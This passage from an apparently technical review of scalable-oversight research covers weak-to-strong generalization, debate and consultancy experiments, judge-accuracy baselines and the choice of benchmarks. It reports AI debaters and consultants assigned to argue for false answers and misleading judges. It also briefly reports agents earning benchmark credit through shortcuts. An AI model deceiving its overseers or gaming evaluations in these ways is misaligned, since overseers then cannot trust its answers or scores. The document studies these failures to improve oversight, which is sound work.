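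The last term cannot be negative if T is among the predictions the student can make and those predictions form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. If the term were negative, moving slightly from S towards T would bring the student closer to W, but S is already the closest point. Dropping the last term and rearranging gives the inequality. The student does not inherit the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot express, and the misfit measures the size of that part.

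Charikar and colleagues found that gain and misfit were almost equal on artificial data and closely related on three real datasets of molecular properties. The guarantee is not exact on real data, where the student may be unable to represent the truth perfectly. On one of the molecular datasets, they trained the same strong model with eight different supervisors and predicted each student's error as its supervisor's error minus the misfit. Every student's average error was higher than predicted, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of roughly 1.1 to 1.2, but the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

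A student's disagreement with its supervisor is evidence of improvement only if there is already reason to think that the student understands the task better. When the researchers swapped the models, so that the one with the better internal representation supplied the labels, the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse. Estimating the size of the gain requires no correct labels, but knowing its direction depends on assuming that the student understands the task better.

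*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the setting of most PGR experiments. It also relaxes the convexity condition, which adds an error term that shrinks as the student combines more models.

Misfit measures how much of the weak model's error the student avoids, but not which errors it will copy. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) explains which errors are copied by comparing the two models' representations. The damaging errors come from distinctions that the weak model's main features miss and the strong model's main features capture, because the strong model can learn these mistakes. Other errors do little harm on new examples, even when the student has memorised them in training. A measure of the overlap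 between what the weak model misses and what the strong model captures, which requires no correct labels, predicted trends in student performance in experiments with 52 language models and 150 small transformers.

### The role of pretraining

In 2026, researchers looked to pretraining to explain the student's better representation. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining. Supervisors with about a billion parameters taught each checkpoint to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later checkpoints overtook it, then levelled off. All the checkpoints of a model had the same number of parameters, so size alone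 could not have produced the gain.

Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear probe could already separate good replies from bad ones using the pretrained model's representations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance. This is partly expected because the students were linear classifiers trained on the same fixed representations.

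The researchers offer an explanation based on a mathematical model in which the correct answer depends on one direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student with a random starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, so noise overwhelms the signal and the student fails even with correct labels. Pretraining starts the student near the correct direction, and weak labels can then pull it closer until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. However, the researchers chose a kind of task that a student cannot learn from scratch under these conditions, so the need for pretraining is partly built into the mathematical model.

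Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining supplies less. In their setup, it identifies only a small group of dimensions that contains the right direction, and the student has to find that direction from the weak labels. They prove that the number of labels it needs grows with s^1.5, where s is the number of dimensions in the group, regardless of the size of the whole space. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, a student that has narrowed 10,000 dimensions to 100 needs on the order of 1,000 labels, while a learner that hasn't narrowed them needs at least about 10,000. On this account, the weak labels only have to indicate which of the student's existing concepts the task is about.

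They also prove that their weak-to-strong method preserves the student's other abilities in cases where standard fine-tuning would erase related ones. But the two methods differ in their inputs as well as their teachers. The weak-to-strong student trains on inputs it generates itself, almost all of them relevant to the task, so the advantage may not carry over to experiments that use a fixed dataset, as OpenAI's did.

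If the strong model learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining, a high PGR shows that the weak labels were good enough to draw out that knowledge. A high PGR gives less reason to expect success on a task for which the model learned no suitable concept in pretraining.

A student may also outperform its teacher for reasons other than pretraining. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a student and teacher that are the same kind of linear model, with the same capacity and training method and no pretraining. They show that the student can still outperform its teacher if it receives a suitable number of weak labels. With too few, it learns too little of the task, and with too many, it has enough information to reproduce the teacher's errors. An intermediate number can convey most of what the teacher got right while preventing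 the student from copying the errors. This intermediate range is wide in some conditions and splits into two separate ranges in others.

Linear models are far simpler than language models, but a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, cited by Zeinalpour and Najafi, found a similar pattern. Beyond a certain point, adding examples labelled by the weaker model reduced the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much more capable. A PGR measured with 10,000 weak labels may therefore not hold with a million, even with the same models and task.

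## Measuring whether debate helps a judge

Weak-to-strong training takes the supervisor's mistakes as given, while debate tries to prevent them by rewarding a second AI system when the judge notices an error in the first one's argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

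### The protocol and its variants

1. Two debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave more true and useful information.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each of them only for beating the other.

Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which the judge prefers. The debater for Alaska says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the debater for Bali answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare the two places in full, because each debater raises the point most likely to decide the question.

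The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater trained to win will learn to tell the truth. Researchers test the assumption by measuring judge accuracy.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on small pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named 59.4% of the digits correctly. In the debate, an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though a win required defeating all nine possible lies.

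Small changes to the rules had large effects. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games. It won 81.5% when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

In the original debate proposal, the debaters choose their own answers. Most researchers who test debate between language models instead assign the correct answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other, because they want to know whether the judge can recognise a lie, and two honest debaters would not test that. Many also have both debaters write at the same time and show each the other's statement only in the next round, which removes the advantage of speaking second.

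More rounds give an honest debater more chances to expose a lie, but they also show the judge more of the evidence, until the judge knows almost as much as the debaters and there is little knowledge gap left to test. A language model can judge thousands of debates cheaply, but its training data may have included the answers. Experimenters also decide whether the judge can see the material being debated. Hiding it gives the debaters more knowledge than the judge even when their abilities are similar, but debate can then help simply because the debaters quote the material.

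### What to compare judge accuracy with

A judge who guesses between two answers will be right 50% of the time, but judges often do better than that without help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that people asked about stories they had never seen chose the right answer 60% of the time from the wording alone. Researchers therefore need to measure how well judges do unaided.

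Judges might also improve after hearing from anyone who has read the story, even without an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which the judge can question a single expert, to separate this effect from the effect of debate. The consultant has to defend the correct answer in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The consultant can also write twice as much per round as each debater, so that the judge can read the same amount under either protocol.

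As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person who has to decide whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But ordinary assistants don't argue for a wrong answer half of the time, as a consultant does. Michael and colleagues chose this rate so that the consultant's answer is as likely to be right as wrong, like each debater's answer in a debate, and to represent a worst case in which training on human ratings has taught a model to sound right instead of being right.

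Consultancy lowers judge accuracy by design because it forces the consultant to argue for some wrong answers. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right exactly half of the time, however much the consultant knew. Judges who know little about a subject may come close to this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a model was equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims to people who had little confidence in their own answer.

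In an experiment by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Their accuracy was 70% after debate and 60% after consultancy. The 60% combines sessions where the consultant argued for the truth, in which judges were right 84% of the time, with sessions where it argued for a falsehood, in which they were right 37% of the time.

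Suppose the consultant had chosen its own side, had been right about 90% of the claims, and had been just as convincing as before. The judges' accuracy would then have been

0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% = 79%

which is 9 points better than debate instead of 10 points worse. The two protocols would have tied with a consultant who was right about 70% of the claims. This is only a rough guide, because a consultant who is sincerely mistaken may be more convincing than one ordered to defend an answer it would reject.

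In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which side to argue. Fabien Roger argued for this method in *Open consultancy* (2024), provided that developers train the system to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use it as their main baseline in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, because ordinary consultancy can be artificially weak when the system is forced to argue for a false answer.

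Open consultancy has the opposite weakness, since a judge can score well by trusting a consultant who is usually right. That score gives little indication of how the judge would cope with a system that lies on the few questions where lying matters. If researchers report accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants, as Rahman and colleagues did, readers can calculate the judge's accuracy for any mixture of the two.

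Another baseline, double consultancy, shows whether it helps the judge when debaters respond to each other. The judge reads a separate case for each answer, and neither consultant responds to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared the protocols using models trained to argue.

| Judge accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions |
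|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points on both kinds of question. On the easier questions, almost all of this advantage came from hearing a case for each side. On the harder ones, debate still beat double consultancy by 3.7 points, so the debaters' replies to each other may also have helped. Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

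### Stories the judge has not read

Most of the evidence on debate comes from QuALITY, the story-comprehension test that Bowman and colleagues used in their sandwiching experiment. The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer, supporting each argument with up to three short extracts from the story. The researchers then gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. The workers could search the story during that time, so it was only partly hidden from them.

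On the largest group of questions, workers with only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Adding the extracts raised this to 73.3%, and with both the extracts and the arguments it was 71.7%. The extracts helped, but the arguments had no clear effect. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments and had chosen to ignore them.

The opposing arguments in this experiment did not refer to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment and let them abstain. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments too. None of these differences was statistically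 significant.

Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, who saw only the arguments and accompanying short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from a university debating team, to act as debaters, consultants and judges. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so judges usually began with almost no idea which was right.

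The judge decided when to stop and received a score that rewarded both honesty about uncertainty and speed:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of 80% after two extra rounds would score −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. A judge who gave each answer a probability of 50% at the start would score −1. Khan and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with stronger models as debaters and both people and models as judges.

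| Debaters | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 84% for human debaters comes from 154 debates and the 74% from 96 consultancies. The difference has a p-value of 0.04, so if the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. With this many sessions, the true advantage of debate could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. These calculations overstate the certainty because they treat every session as independent, although the same people judged many of them. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy only in June 2023,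 four months after data collection began, and some of the participants had changed by then.

Other details make the result more credible. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the average story and consultants 5.8%, yet judges did better after debates, so debate did more than pass on quotations. Judges also scored better on average after human debates (−0.89) than after human consultancies (−1.24). Judges of consultancies were right about three-quarters of the time, but they lost so many points for extra rounds and confident mistakes that they would have scored better by declaring complete uncertainty at the start.

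Judges also went wrong for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant that an opponent could have supplied. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had used the evidence poorly. More skilful debaters might use it better, but they might also lie better when assigned the wrong answer, and an experiment with these debaters can't show which effect would be larger.

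Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, and forcing the consultant to lie had the opposite effect from the COVID-19 experiment. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, but in only 74% of those where it defended the right one. GPT-4 lied so badly that its arguments revealed the right answer, whereas dishonest human consultants succeeded 40% of the time. A consultancy baseline therefore depends on both how often the consultant has to lie and how well it can.

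Khan and colleagues obtained stronger arguments by having the model write 16 versions of each one and keeping the version that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were then more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). The first result is much stronger evidence than the second, though all 953 judgments came from only 21 people. The option to ask questions did not make judges of debates more accurate.

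More persuasive debaters also raised the accuracy of model judges, while more persuasive consultants lowered it. Persuasive skill helped debaters more when they defended the correct answer. A consultant's skill made wrong answers more convincing, and there was no opponent to object.

These results depend on software that confirmed each quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. The main difference between the debaters and the judges was also that the debaters had read the text. When judges can see everything the debaters see, the gains have generally been smaller and less consistent.

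### Judges who already hold an opinion

A supervisor may have firm views about medicine or politics, though few people have opinions about an obscure science-fiction story. Researchers can measure the effect of such views by asking judges for their answer before and after the debate. The first answer also serves as each judge's individual baseline.

For the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each protocol had 448 sessions, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. Final accuracy was 10.1 points higher in the debates, but the debates also started 1.8 points higher, so the difference in improvement was 8.3 points.

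The advantage was concentrated among people with mainstream views, who were 71.1% accurate after debate and 55.9% accurate after consultancy (p < 0.01). Consultants talked them out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debates. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points (p = 0.2), which is too weak to show that debate helped them more than consultancy did, but a sample of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. The 896 sessions also came from 68 people who each judged several claims, so the overall result is less certain than it would be if the sessions were independent.

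The judges also stated their confidence, which Rahman and colleagues assessed with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always answered 50%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on less familiar subjects. The researchers chose ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. One pair is about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and gave up. The researchers did not have experts check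 the statements.

Participants first stated their general beliefs about the topic, so that the researchers could balance the groups between people with correct and mistaken beliefs. They then chose one statement from a pair, gave their confidence, either read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each person took part in only one debate or consultancy, which avoids the problem of repeated judgments by the same people.

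The experiment had 507 participants according to the paper, although the group sizes in its results add up to 493. One group of 89 answered a question about a different part of the same topic after the debate. The other four groups answered the same question twice.

| What participants saw | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
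| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The "after" figures for the last two groups come from the answers people gave after the debate and before the discussion.

In the main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who only read a debate. Carro and colleagues checked this rise with McNemar's test, which uses only the people who changed their answer. Of these, 19 switched towards the truth and 4 switched away from it. If debate had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely. The researchers also applied the Holm correction, which raises p-values to compensate for running many tests. The corrected p-value was 0.028,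 which is reasonable evidence of a real improvement.

The size of that improvement is less certain. This group started well below 50%, probably by bad luck, so some of the rise may be a return to chance. Its final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The two discussion groups, which had also read a debate by then, improved less. Neither result was significant after correction.

Across the three debate groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% among 324 people, a gain of 10 points instead of 16. In this larger sample, both the improvement and the final score are clearly better than chance. After debate, about 35% of people who started with the wrong answer switched, compared with 16% of those who started with the right one. After consultancy, the two rates were almost the same, at 41% and 44%.

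Accuracy did not improve after consultancy, but this does not prove that debate is better, because one group's improvement can be statistically significant and another's not even when the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The combined debate groups finished about 10 points above the consultancy group, which had only 80 people, and a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the difference. Debate also beat consultancy by about 10 points in three other experiments, one with human debaters, one with GPT-4-Turbo and one on COVID-19, which makes a real difference more likely. In all four experiments, however, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer about half the time.

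Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell. Among people who only read a debate, average confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%.

The 89 people who answered a different question after the debate scored 50.6% before it and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learned carried over to related questions, but the final score was not significantly above chance.

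The researchers also formed artificial juries of three from people who had read the same debate. A majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements had a corrected p-value of 0.028. But the 72 juries reused the judgments of people in the debate groups, so they are not independent confirmation. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the group that talked with other people, while their confidence rose again.

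Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Three small open models became less accurate, including Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The commercial models probably knew many of the facts from training, so debate could add little to what they knew and could easily confuse them.

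To give debate room to help, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 judges improved slightly when given the correct belief and got slightly worse when given the mistaken one. A model that kept its assigned belief may have been following instructions, so these results are weaker evidence of a judge's ability to weigh arguments than the human results are.

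### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient

In most of these experiments, the judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, shown in random order. Accuracy works well there because a judge who always picks the first answer scores only 50%. Accuracy is less informative when the judge sees one proposed answer and has to approve or reject it. If 80% of the proposed answers are right, a judge who approves everything scores 80% without telling right answers from wrong ones.

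Suppose there are 100 proposed answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A second judge approves 65 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones. This judge is also correct 80 times out of 100, but can clearly tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. Two other scores reveal the difference:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
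| Approves 65 of 80 right answers, rejects 15 of 20 wrong ones | 80% | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. For each kind of answer,

F1 = 2 × correctly identified ÷ (2 × correctly identified + false alarms + misses)

The judge who approves every answer identifies all 80 right answers, with 20 false alarms and no misses, for an F1 of 160 ÷ 180 = 0.89. This judge identifies no wrong answers, so the F1 for those is 0 and the average is 0.44. The second judge scores 0.87 on right answers and 0.60 on wrong ones.

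Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 because accuracy gives a high score to a judge who approves everything when most answers are right. Judges in their experiments often approved whatever a consultant defended. When debate raised macro-F1 in these tests, where the judge could see the whole task, much of the improvement came from recognising wrong answers.

However, the macro-F1 of a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones depends on the share of answers that are right. A judge who approves every answer scores 0.44 when 80% are right but 0.33 when half are. Readers therefore can't compare macro-F1 across two sets of questions without knowing that share for each.

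The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem. Let a and b be the numbers of right answers that the judge approves and rejects, and c and d the numbers of wrong answers that the judge approves and rejects. Then

MCC = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For the second judge, this is (65 × 15 − 15 × 5) ÷ √(80 × 20 × 70 × 30), or 0.49. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge who is always wrong scores −1, and a judge scores 0 if the verdicts have no connection to the truth, whatever the share of right answers. When a judge gives the same verdict every time, the formula divides zero by zero, which researchers count as 0 by convention.

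For yes-or-no verdicts, the MCC equals the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth. Rahman and colleagues report that this correlation was 0.41 for their human judges after debate and 0.20 after consultancy. Readers cannot tell from the coefficient alone whether a consultancy judge's errors were split about evenly between true and false claims or were nearly all on false ones.

The kind of error a judge makes matters if its verdicts will be used to train a model. As Elasky and colleagues point out, approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. If researchers publish all four counts (right and wrong answers, each approved or rejected), readers can see both kinds of error and calculate whichever score they prefer.

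## Choosing tasks, and how results change with them

The same method can do well on one task and badly on another. Plain weak-to-strong training, for example, recovered far more of the performance gap on language tests than on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Results for debate vary just as much, so readers can conclude little from a reported gain unless they know which task was used.

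### What a proxy task needs

A usable proxy task has reliable answers, a real gap between the supervisor and the supervised system, room for improvement, and errors like those expected in practice.

Errors in the answer key distort results most when the supervised model is good. Suppose a model gets 96% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and the answer key is wrong on a random 4%. Half of the model's apparent mistakes will then be mistakes in the key, and a judge who correctly sides with the model on those questions will be marked wrong. Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) read 12 debates in which their strongest judge picked the wrong answer on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation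 that suited its answer.

The gap has to come from the ability that the task is supposed to test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) calls this protocol validity, which means that nobody can earn the score without the ability. An audit of 2,385 records of AI agents working on 15 benchmarks found that some agents had earned credit through shortcuts, which inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00 in paired comparisons. If a strong model finds a shortcut and a weak one doesn't, the gap in their scores may not reflect a gap in ability.

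Room for improvement matters most for PGR, because dividing by a tiny gap can make a trivial gain look large. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical exam on which the supervisor scored 25.7% and the ceiling was 27.6%. One student scored 26.5%, an improvement of less than one percentage point, but its PGR was about 0.43.

Making the errors realistic is the hardest requirement to meet. Someone who reviews an AI system's code will mostly see harmless programs, with an occasional bad one that may be well disguised. A test with equal numbers of harmless and bad programs can't show whether the reviewer would catch a rare bad one.

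### The shortage of suitable benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. A judge can then score almost perfectly by trusting the model, so researchers can't tell a good oversight method from blind trust. Shi and colleagues had already found that tasks below their 70% limit were becoming scarce. Elasky and colleagues looked for difficult tasks with answers that a program could check, but most of the benchmarks they surveyed were saturated or unreliably labelled.

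They settled on two tasks. The first was a set of 976 programming-competition problems from CodeContests+, which has improved hidden tests. The second was the 120 evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which are abstract puzzles where the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Their best debater solved 62.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

Debate can help repair a faulty benchmark. In BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the debaters' arguments exposed cases where the tests did not match the written instructions, and Elasky and colleagues used them to compile a corrected version.

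### Judges who lack information and judges who lack ability

The largest known difference between tasks is whether the judge lacks information or ability. Judges in the experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues lacked information because the story was hidden from them. A future supervisor may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations on 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and consultants, and four language models of different strength served as judges.

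| Tasks | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three reading tasks with the text hidden from the judge | Better | Better for all but the weakest judge |
| Five visible text tasks: general knowledge, misconceptions, logic, graduate science, and school mathematics solved in code | Better | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
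| Visible college-level questions with images | Better | No clear difference |

The consultants had to defend a wrong answer half of the time, so comparing debate with the judge alone is a more demanding test than comparing it with consultancy. On the visible text tasks, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little (p = 0.037), but its effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.1).

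Even on the hidden-text tasks, every judge did better by reading the text than by hearing a debate about it, so much of debate's benefit there may come from the quoted passages. This would also explain why stronger debaters raised judge accuracy on those tasks but had no clear effect on tasks without hidden text, where the judge depended less on the debaters.

Debate helps less when the judge lacks ability, because the judge still has to understand the argument. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that their strongest judge got wrong on a formal logic test. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, although the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's case.

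When the stronger model chose its own side, it was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the visible-text questions and 71% of the questions with images. Consultants who had chosen a wrong answer convinced judges about as often as those who had chosen the right one. Adding an opponent made judges much more likely to reject a wrong choice but somewhat less likely to accept a right one. On the hidden-text questions, where the choice was usually right, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy than with debate. A test in which the stronger model is rarely wrong can therefore favour the protocol that is worse at catching its mistakes.

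### When a critic helps on visible problems

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found much larger gains with visible problems, but only for some pairs of models. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. The same model also plays a critic, which says whether it agrees with the solution, and both sides argue for their positions. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

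The researchers also examined a sample of the judges' explanations to see whether each judge had worked through the problem or just summarised what the debaters said. The last two columns show how often judges who judged correctly had done their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
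| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, but those in the bottom two are not. The experiments were large enough that a true gain of more than about 3 to 5 points in the bottom two is unlikely.

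Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the three successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they gained most of its ability but little beyond it. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge working alone, and the judge did less checking after seeing the critic's view.

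Whether a pairing succeeded depended on the critic's advantage over the judge. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two unsuccessful pairings, so that difference doesn't explain why some pairings succeeded and others didn't.

When the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening position, its macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from its score after the full debate. In the successful pairings, it reached the same verdict both ways in 94 to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second consultant was less effective. On code, the second consultant did not significantly improve the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points.

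The size of the gain also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. The researchers gave the same code debates to the same judge with a simpler prompt, and then to a stronger judge with the original prompt.

| Judge of the Qwen3.5-122B code debates | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 points |
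| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 points |

The score after debate barely changed, while the baseline rose by 11 points. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check, which made the smaller judge worse at assessing a one-sided case. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the ARC-AGI-2 experiments with a simpler prompt. Those experiments used only 120 puzzles, so the two gains could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 25 points.

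Five pairings are too few to establish the explanation. The two conditions always occurred together or not at all, so the experiments can't show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and two of the three were on logic puzzles. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring the critic's advantage on new pairings and predicting the results before running any debates.

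### When the better protocol depends on the judge

Debaters who must defend a fixed position can't admit that the opponent is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets debaters change their answers. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. In each of up to five turns, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the discussion ends when they agree. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

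The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Two separate cases, no interaction | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
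| Better of the two models, without a judge | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and dataset, averaging 62.1% overall against debate's 49.2%. But always accepting the better model's answer would have scored 64.6%. Choosing between the two models' answers by coin toss would have scored 50%, slightly more than debate.

Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate disappeared with better judges. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest of three judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind with the other two. These are small differences on 367 questions, and Jiang and colleagues made this comparison with only one pair of models.

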